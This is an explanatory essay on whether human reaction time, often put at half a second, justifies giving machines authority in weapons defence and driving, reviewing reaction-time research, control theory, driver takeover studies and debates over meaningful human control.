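# Human reaction time and the case for machine autonomy in weapons and safety systems

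## What is the half-second limit, and what is it said to justify?

Human reaction time is the time from the appearance of a signal to the start of a person's response. In some tasks, it is too long for the response to be useful. Engineers and military planners cite it, often as half a second, when they argue that machines must make certain decisions, both in weapons that intercept incoming rockets and in civil equipment such as automatic brakes.

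Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has cited the half-second limit more than once in arguing for automation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), an article on dividing work between people and computers, she gave lapses of vigilance, fatigue and "the ~ 0.5 second neuromuscular lag present in every human" as reasons to automate routine control tasks. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society, she wrote that even someone who is watching perfectly needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, and that this is why militaries let systems that defend against rocket attacks authorise a launch.

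The two statements concern different tasks. In 2014 Cummings was writing about skill-based behaviour, the engineer Jens Rasmussen's term for practised movements that correct an error almost automatically, such as holding an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed. A computer with good sensors can make such corrections in microseconds, so a half-second delay is a clear disadvantage. By 2019 Cummings was using the same half second to support giving machines authority over a weapons launch, a task that also requires correctly judging what the weapon will hit. *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications* (Cummings and Ryan, 2013) had already used nearly the same wording about drivers of partly automated cars, citing a textbook, Jagacinski and Flach's *Control Theory for Humans* (2003). None of Cummings's three texts reports a measurement of its own.

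Strictly, neuromuscular lag is only the delay that nerves and muscles add. Cummings uses the term loosely for the whole time between seeing and acting, including the time the brain takes to recognise a problem and choose a response, and people debating autonomy usually do too. The half-second threshold is the resulting rule of thumb that a person needs at least about 0.5 seconds to see a problem and act on it. The figure is rough, because people respond faster than that to a simple, expected signal and much more slowly to a confusing one.

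### The argument step by step

A threat's time budget is the time between detecting it and the last moment when a response can still work. The reasoning behind Cummings's remark about defensive weapons can be divided into five steps.

1. People need at least about half a second to see a problem and act on it. This is an empirical claim, and experiments can check it.
2. Some threats have a time budget of less than half a second. This is empirical too, and the answer differs from threat to threat and with the range of the sensors. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of active protection systems, which armoured vehicles carry and which destroy incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds.
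3. A response that comes after the time budget has run out is useless. For a warhead this is close to true by definition. For a car it is often false, since late braking still lowers the speed of the crash.
4. A machine can respond in time. This is an empirical claim about a particular machine.
5. So the machine should decide. This is a value judgement. It rests on a view about which is worse, a threat that gets through or a machine that fires in error, and on a view about whether a machine may settle that question at all.

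Some machines react more slowly than the people they would replace. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a study of robots that take their instructions from language models, recorded median delays per command of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three small commercial models with caching switched on, and 1.26 to 1.81 seconds for a model running on local hardware. The study concluded that simple deterministic monitors on board the robot must handle anything urgent. Machines that apply fixed rules to radar data are fast, but a designer who replaces those rules with a slower kind of reasoning can lose the speed that justified the automation.

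A machine must respond correctly as well as in time, and Cummings did not assume that it would. She noted in the 2019 essay that people dispute the accuracy of the Patriot missile system and of Israel's Iron Dome, and she argued that computer vision was too unreliable for weapons that must find moving targets in unfamiliar surroundings. She wanted people to keep identifying the targets in those missions. Her half-second argument therefore applies to defence against incoming fire, not to autonomous weapons in general.

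Even within defence, the half-second limit justifies less than it seems to. According to ARI, rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds are intercepted seconds after radar detects them. A person can press a button in that time, but may not be able to work out what the object is, whether it will land on anything that matters and which of several to shoot first. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on authorising weapons in advance, states the limit more carefully, saying that human participation stops being useful when a system responds faster than a person could "comprehend or react". The half-second rule of thumb covers only reaction, although comprehension usually takes longer.

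Someone can also accept all the facts and still reject the conclusion. Cummings and Ryan described the same split over driverless cars, where some people hold that a machine should never take a human life, despite the promise of fewer deaths overall. Pre-authorisation is a way to keep the machine's speed without handing over the whole decision, because a person decides beforehand which actions the machine may take, where, when and against what. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) takes this approach. It notes that a US bill on autonomous weapons exempts missile defence, interprets the exemption as an admission that some threats move too fast for a person to approve each shot, and asks which other missions could lawfully run on limits that a commander sets in advance.

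The half-second argument is easy to confuse with the tempo argument, the claim that a force must automate because its opponent will otherwise act faster. The tempo argument depends on what an enemy chooses to build, whereas the half-second argument applies whenever a threat, such as a grenade in flight, arrives too quickly for the crew to react.

### Where the idea comes from

The comparison between human and machine abilities dates back to at least 1951, when a group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University reported to the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. This became known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines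 are better at"). The entries in the rows below are not matched pairs.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
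| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Speed is the first item in the machine column of the list by Fitts and colleagues. In support, they wrote that a person needs over 0.1 seconds to begin moving a control even in ideal conditions, and they cited flight tests in which blindfolded, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.35 to 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see. The half-second figure does not appear in the passage. The half-second argument relies on speed alone, but a decision to fire involves several rows of the list, including judgement, which is in the human column.

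Critics have objected that such lists treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Cummings herself reported in 2014 the complaint that they give engineers a possibly mistaken justification for replacing the person. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that asking "who does what" cannot work, because automation changes the work left to people, who then have to adapt their skills and routines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that the tradition Fitts helped to found tried to make people perform more like the machines it compared them to.

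De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, arguing that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. But they defended it as a theory that explains such choices, and said outright that it was not meant to guide engineering decisions. This concedes a good deal to Dekker and Woods, since the half-second argument is an attempt to guide a decision.

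The objection probably has least force against systems such as active protection. No soldier ever shot down a rocket-propelled grenade by hand, so the machine displaces nobody. It has much more force in driving or long-range air defence, where a person used to do the work and now watches a machine do it. Fitts and colleagues anticipated this problem. They thought people were poor monitors and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. They also warned that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. The controller needs what later researchers call situational awareness: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

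### Levels, loops and the meaning of "autonomous"

Fitts and colleagues described four possible arrangements, from fully automatic control to human control with better displays. Later scales were finer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published one with ten levels of automation in 2000, which Cummings reproduced in 2014. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it proposes a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its proposal if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in what it tells people afterwards. At level 10 it ignores them.

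Debates about weapons use a coarser vocabulary:

- With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the system acts with no person able to intervene in time.

Level 5 matches the first arrangement and level 6 the second, but the words "in time" make the boundary between them unclear. If a weapon gives its operator only 0.3 seconds to veto an attack, the operator is nominally on the loop but could not use the veto in practice. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) poses this problem for a weapon whose operator has very little time to override an attack, and asks under what conditions the operator can actually do so. The weapon's design alone cannot settle whether the operator is on the loop, because the same weapon may leave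 its operator on the loop against a slow aircraft and out of the loop against a fast missile.

Sources also disagree about what "autonomous" means. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Cummings called a system automated if it follows fixed if-then rules and so gives the same output for the same input, and autonomous if it reasons from probabilities, makes a best guess and may behave differently on different occasions. By that test Patriot and Iron Dome are mainly automated. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, quoted by Heller (2023), instead defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accordingly counts Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx gun among weapons that have had autonomous functions for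 decades. Schraagen (2024) doubts that any system is autonomous without qualification and uses the term "bounded autonomy".

The functional definition is more useful for questions of control, so "autonomous weapon" here means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Cummings's distinction still matters for the claim that a machine can respond correctly as well as quickly, because engineers can test fixed rules against known inputs far more easily than a system that relies on probabilities.

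### Meaningful human control, and the missing legal number

People who want to limit autonomous weapons usually ask for meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate, as a legal requirement for each individual attack (*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*). The idea still has advocates, including DiNapoli (2026), who argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control in the US Defense Department's use of AI.

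Cummings thinks the phrase ill-defined. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can abort, and she considers people under that kind of pressure likely to fail. She would rather certify the weapon and the choice of target beforehand. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the undefined standard useless and potentially harmful, but wants to repair it with a test that weighs time, geography and discernment.

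No law, treaty or military directive appears to set half a second as the point at which a machine may take over. The definition Heller quotes from Directive 3000.09 depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further operator input, and it gives no time limit. The US bill discussed in Small Wars Journal exempts defensive systems by type. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds for human supervision, which is ten times the half-second threshold, and excludes systems such as active protection because physics determines how quickly they must respond.

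## How quickly can a person react?

A person waiting to press a single key when a light comes on usually starts to press it after about 0.2 seconds. A driver who comes upon an unexpected object in the road takes more than a second to brake. Nerves and muscles work at much the same speed in both cases. The driver spends most of the extra time working out what has appeared and what to do about it, and also has to move a foot.

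### From eye to hand

The eye takes several hundredths of a second to convert light into nerve signals and pass them to the brain. Recognising a familiar kind of object takes roughly another tenth of a second. The brain then selects a response and sends a command down the nerves, the muscles build up force, and the hand moves.

Nerve conduction accounts for very little of a person's reaction time. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz determined that signals travel through the nervous system at about 60 metres per second (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020, *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*). At that speed, a command takes about 0.017 seconds to travel the metre from brain to hand. Reaction times were far longer, which suggested that the brain also needs time to perceive and decide.

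Muscles are slower than nerves. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a report for NATO's aerospace research group, gives values for a person pushing a stiff rudder pedal. These work out to about 0.1 seconds between the command reaching the muscle and the force on the pedal.

Movement time depends on the task. According to Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, complex movements take longer, practice shortens them, and the arousal of an emergency speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones. A finger resting on a key hardly has to move, while a driver's foot must travel from the accelerator to the brake. Strictly, reaction time ends when the movement starts, but braking studies usually measure until the driver applies the brakes, so their figures include movement time.

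Another well-known half second comes from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who argued that brain activity must last about that long before a person becomes consciously aware of a touch. People often respond sooner than that, so his claim is about awareness and doesn't set a minimum time for action.

### Donders's subtraction method

Nobody in the nineteenth century could watch the stages inside the brain. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time them indirectly by giving people three tasks that differed in what the brain had to do:

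- In a simple reaction, one light can come on and the person presses one key.
- In a go/no-go reaction, several lights can come on and the person responds to only one of them.
- In a choice reaction, several lights can come on and each has its own key.

The go/no-go task adds a step to the simple task, telling the lights apart, and the choice task adds another, picking a key. Suppose a person takes 0.20 seconds in the simple task, 0.25 in the go/no-go task and 0.30 in the choice task. By subtraction, telling the lights apart takes 0.05 seconds and picking a key takes another 0.05. Donders found that simple reactions were the fastest and choice reactions the slowest.

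The subtraction method assumes that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful. Someone who knows which key to press can prepare the finger before the light comes on, so the simple task may shorten the muscular stage as well as remove the choice. Subtraction is therefore safer for comparing whole tasks than for timing individual mental stages. McRuer and Krendel noted that early researchers often attributed delays to the wrong component, and hoped their own breakdown of pilots' delays would not repeat the mistake.

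### Choosing between responses

A person takes longer to respond when more responses are possible. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick measured how much longer. He arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and connected each to a Morse key under a different finger. A random lamp lit up every five seconds, and the participant pressed the matching key. Hick was the only participant in his first experiment and practised for more than 8,000 trials beforehand.

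His results, together with those that Ray Hyman published a year later, led to the Hick-Hyman law:

time = a + b log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is the time that does not depend on the choice, and b is the time added each time the number of alternatives doubles. Psychologists call log₂ n the uncertainty of the signal and measure it in bits. Hick got a better fit with n + 1, which allows for the person's uncertainty about whether any lamp will light.

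Liu and colleagues report that experiments like Hick's, with lamps and keys, gave a slope of about 0.2 seconds per bit. If a is also 0.2 seconds, a person takes 0.2 seconds to react with one lamp, 0.4 with two, 0.6 with four and 0.8 with eight. With three lamps, the reaction takes 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.58, or about 0.52 seconds, which uses up the half second.

Usher, Olami and McClelland proposed an explanation for why reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. They modelled the choice as a race in which evidence builds up for each alternative until one reaches a threshold. With more alternatives, a wrong one is more likely to be ahead at any given moment, so the person has to raise the threshold to stay equally accurate. Reaching a higher threshold takes longer, and in their model the required rise is roughly logarithmic. Someone who has to answer faster can do so by accepting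 more errors.

Reaction time depends on how likely each signal is as well as on how many there are. When Hyman made some signals more likely than others, reaction time followed the average uncertainty. If one of two lamps lights up nine times in ten, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the predicted average time, with the same a and b, falls from 0.4 to 0.29 seconds. The rare lamp carries 3.3 bits, so the formula predicts 0.86 seconds for it. That is probably too long, because Paul Fitts and others later found that people respond to very unlikely signals faster than the law predicts. Still, an alarm for a real attack is a rare signal, and a laboratory average made up mostly of common signals would understate the delay in responding to it.

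The slope varies with the task and with practice. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, participants rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, and extra alternatives added almost nothing to their reaction times. In another, two months of practice cut the slope from 0.073 to 0.023 seconds per bit. In a third, a participant who had practiced for six months chose among ten keys as quickly as between two. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier findings that the number of alternatives does not affect how long a person takes to start an eye movement.

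Good console design and repeated practice can therefore remove most of the delay in choosing between buttons, but not the delay in deciding what an ambiguous signal means. The Hick-Hyman law is of little use for estimating that second delay, because nearly all the experiments used unmistakable signals with a response fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues think it is unclear how well the law holds for tasks that involve a lot of decision making.

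### Neuromuscular lag in research on pilots

Engineers who study pilots call one part of the delay "neuromuscular lag." According to McRuer and Krendel, the total delay in the easiest control tasks is a central delay, for seeing and processing, plus a neuromuscular delay. Harder tasks add a further delay in the brain. The half second that Cummings cited in 2014 is about five times the neuromuscular delay implied by McRuer and Krendel's pedal values.

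Even that part of the delay varies. People tense their muscles when they have to follow a faster-moving target, which shortens the lag. The total delay is about 0.1 seconds longer with a control stick that moves freely than with one that resists the hand like a stiff spring.

McRuer and Krendel measured total delays from recordings of a professional instructor pilot who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. A screen showed only the error, the gap between where a simulated machine was and where it should have been. The target moved unpredictably, and the pilot tried to keep the error at zero. McRuer and Krendel allowed for the kind of correction that each machine required, then slid the recording of the pilot's actions along the recording of the error until the two matched. The distance they slid it was the delay.

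| What the stick controlled | A comparable real task | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's speed of movement | Steering a car's heading at moderate speed | 0.14 s |
| Its speed, after a short build-up | Rolling a conventional aircraft | 0.16 s |
| Its acceleration | Turning a spacecraft with its damper off | 0.43 s |
| A machine that drifts away from the target by itself | Correcting an aircraft's tendency to spiral | 0.07 s |
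| A drifting machine with a short build-up | Holding the nose of an unstable aircraft steady | 0.20 s |

The same pilot's delay varied sixfold depending on the machine. Acceleration control was slow because the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing as well as to its size, and estimating that rate takes time.

These are effective delays, meaning the lag left after any part the pilot can offset by responding to the error's trend. This is why the shortest is below the 0.1 seconds for muscle alone. Matching recordings by eye is also crude. A more exact analysis of other recordings gave 0.18 seconds for speed control, 0.33 for acceleration control and 0.13 for a drifting machine. McRuer and Krendel warned that such figures come from well-trained, highly motivated men giving the task their full attention, so they are close to the best that people can do.

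### Why delay alone can make a person lose control

A person who responds late to a single event loses the time of the delay. A delay can do more damage when a person is steadying a machine, which requires continuous corrections, because each correction is based on an error that has since changed.

McRuer and Krendel described this with the crossover model. Pilots adapt to the machine they are controlling, and as a result the pilot and machine together behave in much the same way across many different machines:

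w · exp(−Ts) / s

T is the total delay in seconds. The crossover frequency w measures how strongly the pilot and machine together correct an error. It is in radians per second, and one full cycle is 2π, or about 6.3, radians. The symbol s comes from the Laplace transform, which turns equations about change into algebra. Dividing by s represents accumulation over time, and exp(−Ts) represents a delay of T.

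If the target stays still, the model amounts to one rule:

rate of change of the error now = −w × (the error T seconds ago)

With no delay, the error would shrink smoothly, and a larger w would shrink it faster. To find the limit with a delay, suppose that the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking, so that it equals cos(vt) for some frequency v. Its rate of change is then −v sin(vt). The rule requires this to equal −w cos(vt − vT). The sizes of the two sides agree only if v = w. Their timing agrees when the delay is a quarter of a cycle, because cos(x − π/2) = sin(x). So wT = π/2, and the stability limit is

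w = π / (2T)

The swings die away below this value and grow above it. The limit is about 3.1 radians per second when T = 0.5 seconds and about 7.9 when T = 0.2 seconds. At the limit, one full swing takes four times the delay, or two seconds for a person who reacts half a second late.

A driver in a skid can have the same problem. The tail swings left and the driver steers to correct it, but by the time the steering takes effect the tail is already coming back, and the correction pushes it further the other way. The driver may choose the right correction every time and still make the skid worse. Overshooting starts long before control is lost. In the model, the error begins to oscillate once w exceeds 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. For a half-second delay, this threshold is only 0.74 radians per second.

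The person can avoid the oscillation by correcting more gently, but gentle corrections cannot keep up with a fast-moving target or a gusty wind. McRuer and Krendel found that when a disturbance is faster than a certain speed, stronger corrections increase the average error, and in theory the best response is not to correct at all. Pilots do correct less strongly in such conditions, though they have to keep correcting a little to stay in control.

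Gentle corrections fail when a machine is unstable, so that its errors grow on their own. Suppose that an uncorrected error grows as exp(kt), and that the person responds in proportion to the error, T seconds late. Feedback theory shows that no strength of correction can then control the machine unless kT is less than 1. A person with a half-second delay would lose control of anything whose errors double in less than about 0.35 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the figure is about 0.14 seconds. Researchers use this limit to measure a person's delay, by making a simulated machine steadily more unstable until the person loses control. Some aircraft are so unstable that they need a computer to stabilize them, because a pilot would react too late.

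The recordings also allow a check on the half-second figure. In the more exact analysis of speed control, w was 4.75 radians per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds, well below the limit of 8.7. With a half-second delay, the limit would have been 3.1 and nobody could have controlled the machine that tightly. The instructor pilot also held the drifting machine in the fourth row of the table, where k = 2 would have put a pilot with a half-second delay exactly at the point of failure.

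### Braking

Many measurements of human reaction time outside the laboratory come from driving. Green's much-cited 2000 review grouped braking times by how much the driver expected the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) summarises his finding that drivers typically need 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to brake for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path. At 55 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in the extra 0.75 seconds a driver needs to brake for a surprise rather than a fully expected event.

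A fully expected signal favours the driver, since few real emergencies come with a warning. In *Driver's brake-reaction times*, Johansson and Rumar stopped 321 drivers on the open highway and told them they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. They tested five drivers both with and without a warning to allow for its effect.

Other work on surprised drivers gives shorter times than Green's. Four coordinated studies, described in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, found a mean response time of about 1.1 seconds to an unexpected object. In a 2000 reply to Green, Summala objected to any standard value for surprises, because drivers can brake within a second of a highly unexpected event if it is urgent enough.

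Part of the disagreement arises because researchers start timing at different moments. The 1994 road-design guide from AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, starts when the driver recognises that something is in the road. Other researchers start when the object first becomes visible, so their times include the delay before the driver notices it. Visual Expert describes an unusual compromise from 1986, in which Olson and Sivak brought drivers back to the scene and asked where they had first seen the obstacle. By then the drivers knew it was there and could probably spot it sooner, which would make their original reactions look slower than they were.

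Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, rather than staged events. They measured urgency by how quickly the image of the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's eye. Drivers tended to respond quickly once the image was growing by 20 per cent per second, which at a steady closing speed means a collision in about five seconds.

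The clearest evidence comes from 142 events in which the driver had been looking away and looked back after the threat had passed that threshold. These drivers started braking an average of 0.42 seconds after looking back, and 141 of them did so within a second. They braked sooner when the threat was more urgent. In another 122 events, the driver was already watching when the threat passed the threshold. Of these drivers, 16 per cent had already braked, 66 per cent braked within the next second, and 18 per cent took longer.

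The average of 0.42 seconds does not contradict the 1.5 seconds in Green's review. Because a brake light ahead is not yet an emergency, a driver may reasonably wait to see whether the gap is closing. Markkula and colleagues argue that drivers react quickly once the car ahead starts to look larger, and that researchers who time them from the brake light mistake the wait for a slow reaction.

Their sample contains only crashes and near-crashes, so it leaves out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both. The average also counts only drivers who braked. In ten of the crashes the driver did not respond at all, and in eleven other events the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach. The time it takes to move a foot was irrelevant for those drivers. The recordings were also coarse, with ten readings per second for some vehicles and four for others, so a difference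 of a tenth of a second between two groups would mean little.

### Where half a second fits

Half a second overestimates the human delay in most practised, continuous control, including the routine flying that Cummings wanted to automate. A skilled pilot with a responsive machine corrects errors with a delay of 0.2 seconds or less. The delay Cummings cites is more than twice what the best-suited measurements show, but her argument still holds because a computer is even faster.

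The figure is about right for choosing among three unfamiliar keys and for harder control tasks, such as those in which the stick sets the machine's acceleration. It is also roughly how long a driver takes to start braking after looking up to see a fast-approaching vehicle, although one driver may take 0.2 seconds and another 0.8.

Reacting to a surprise takes longer than half a second, often two or three times as long. Even a driver who knows that the signal is coming needs about 0.7 seconds to get a foot onto the brake. An operator whose finger is already on a launch button could react in under half a second, but only if the alarm has just one possible meaning and the operator has decided beforehand to trust it.

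## How quickly can a person understand a situation and decide?

A person can press a button less than half a second after a signal appears, but deciding whether to press it often takes several seconds. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had to take over from an automated car. They looked up from another task an average of 0.5 seconds after the takeover signal, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3 seconds. A typical driver could therefore have swerved before knowing whether the next lane was free.

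### Three levels of situational awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three ascending levels. An operator watching a radar screen might go through them like this:

1. Perception. The operator notices a new aircraft and reads its position, height and speed.
2. Comprehension. The operator works out that it is probably an airliner that has strayed from its route, and not an attacker.
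3. Projection. The operator expects it to pass well to the north within two minutes.

Perception takes time because the eyes see fine detail in only a small area, so a person has to look at one thing after another. People can recognise the gist of a picture after seeing it for 0.02 seconds, but Lu and colleagues think that less than a second is probably too short for moving traffic, which a person has to search. Comprehension takes time because the person has to compare what is there with what they know, and may need to look for more evidence. Projection takes time because it depends on movement, and a person has to watch an object for a while to judge its speed. People cannot see acceleration directly, so they infer it from changes in speed, which takes even longer.

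Researchers often measure situational awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what was happening. Critics object that this tests memory as well as awareness, and samples awareness only when the simulation stops.

### Trading speed for accuracy

When people trade accuracy for speed, their mistakes can be serious. In a 1988 study cited by Lu and colleagues, radiologists who saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second found 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. The short viewing time reduced detection of subtle cancers far more, to less than half the rate achieved with unlimited time.

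The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, describes this trade for a choice between two answers. Suppose an operator has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Evidence for the correct answer builds up at an average rate v, while random noise of strength s pushes the total up and down. The operator decides when the total reaches either +a, which gives the correct answer, or −a, which gives the wrong one. A more cautious operator has a larger a. If the total starts at zero, then

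accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The second formula follows from the first. Evidence grows by v per second on average, so the average total when the person decides is v times the mean decision time. The total is +a after a correct decision and −a after a wrong one, so if P is the accuracy, the average is also a(2P − 1). Dividing this by v gives the mean decision time, and 2P − 1 equals tanh(av/s²).

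Setting v and s to 1 and measuring time in seconds gives these results, which illustrate the model and do not describe any real operator:

| Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 0.77 | 82% | 0.50 s |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| 2.3 | 99% | 2.25 s |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts accuracy from 73 to 95 per cent, but the decision takes about six times as long. An operator who spends an average of half a second on each decision is wrong more than one time in six.

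Ambiguous evidence makes accurate decisions much slower. If v falls by half, evidence builds up half as fast, and the operator also has to double a to stay equally accurate. The mean decision time therefore quadruples, from 1.36 seconds to 5.4 seconds at 95 per cent accuracy. Better sensors can therefore save an operator more time than faster hand movements could.

The model's decision time does not include seeing the signal or moving the hand. The model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate and that the person already knows both possible answers, but someone in an unfamiliar situation must first work out what the possibilities are and where to look. The thresholds stay fixed, although a person with a deadline may accept weaker evidence as time runs out. This version also sets the same threshold for both answers, while an operator may want much stronger evidence before firing than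 before holding fire.

### Taking back control of a car

Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after an automated system hands it back. It matters most in cars at level 3 or above on SAE International's driving automation scale, because their drivers may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. At level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout.

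Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the hazard if the car made no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average times for 520 groups or conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

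Many of the studies compared two conditions, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Difference between the conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
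| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the other figures.

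Drivers take longer to take over control when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and gets into a comfortable position first. The longest average in their collection, nearly 20 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. The trade publication EE World reports that drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Takeover times therefore do not measure the fastest that people can respond, except perhaps in emergencies.

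Several studies in the collection found that drivers with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Lu and colleagues describe another experiment in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. In their 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang and colleagues credit the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer time budgets improve performance. However, Zhang and colleagues measured only time and took the point about quality from earlier work.

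Earlier reviewers suggested that less than seven seconds is too little time for a fully distracted driver to respond, and that ten seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to name a safe figure, because crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average. Groups with slower average responses also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread. The averages leave out drivers who never responded, so they make people look quicker than they are.

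Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator may respond with less urgency than they would on the road because they know that a crash cannot hurt them, but they may also respond faster because they know that a request is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, each participant took over nine times. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h and asked for help seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Participants did a memory task until the request, which came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, so they could expect it within a minute. A driver on a motorway might have been reading for an hour when the request comes. Since drivers in the 2019 analysis were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, experiments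 with many takeovers probably underestimate how long a real first one takes.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used machine learning to predict how well drivers in a simulator would take over. Drivers with better situational awareness responded sooner, particularly when the response was close to a reflex. But spare capacity, the mental effort left over from other tasks, mattered more for the quality of the takeover. A driver may see the hazard and grab the wheel promptly but still steer badly because the previous task has left too little attention for the new one. These results concern prediction and do not prove that freeing up a driver's attention would improve the steering by the same amount. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes earlier work in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers.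 It also describes systems that direct the driver's attention to the most important parts of the scene.

### How awareness grows with time

Lu and colleagues tested awareness separately from steering and braking. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Two groups saw clips that started at different points but ended identically, so the researchers could compare how well people remembered the same scene after watching for longer.

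The participants learned different things at different speeds:

- They knew which lane the cars were in after about 3 seconds, and did not improve significantly after that.
- They counted the cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20.
- They placed the cars about as accurately after 12 seconds as after 20.
- They were still getting better at judging relative speeds between 12 and 20 seconds.

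The order makes sense, because a person has to find a car before watching how it moves. In the eye-tracking data, participants glanced at the mirrors often at first and less often later, as if they were first finding the cars and then following them. Given only the five seconds that ARI has proposed as a minimum for supervising weapons, these participants would have known the cars' lanes but only roughly their speeds.

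Participants were also poor judges of how much they knew. Those who felt they had too little time, or who found the task hard, did not do measurably worse than the others. An operator's sense of being ready is therefore weak evidence that they understand the situation.

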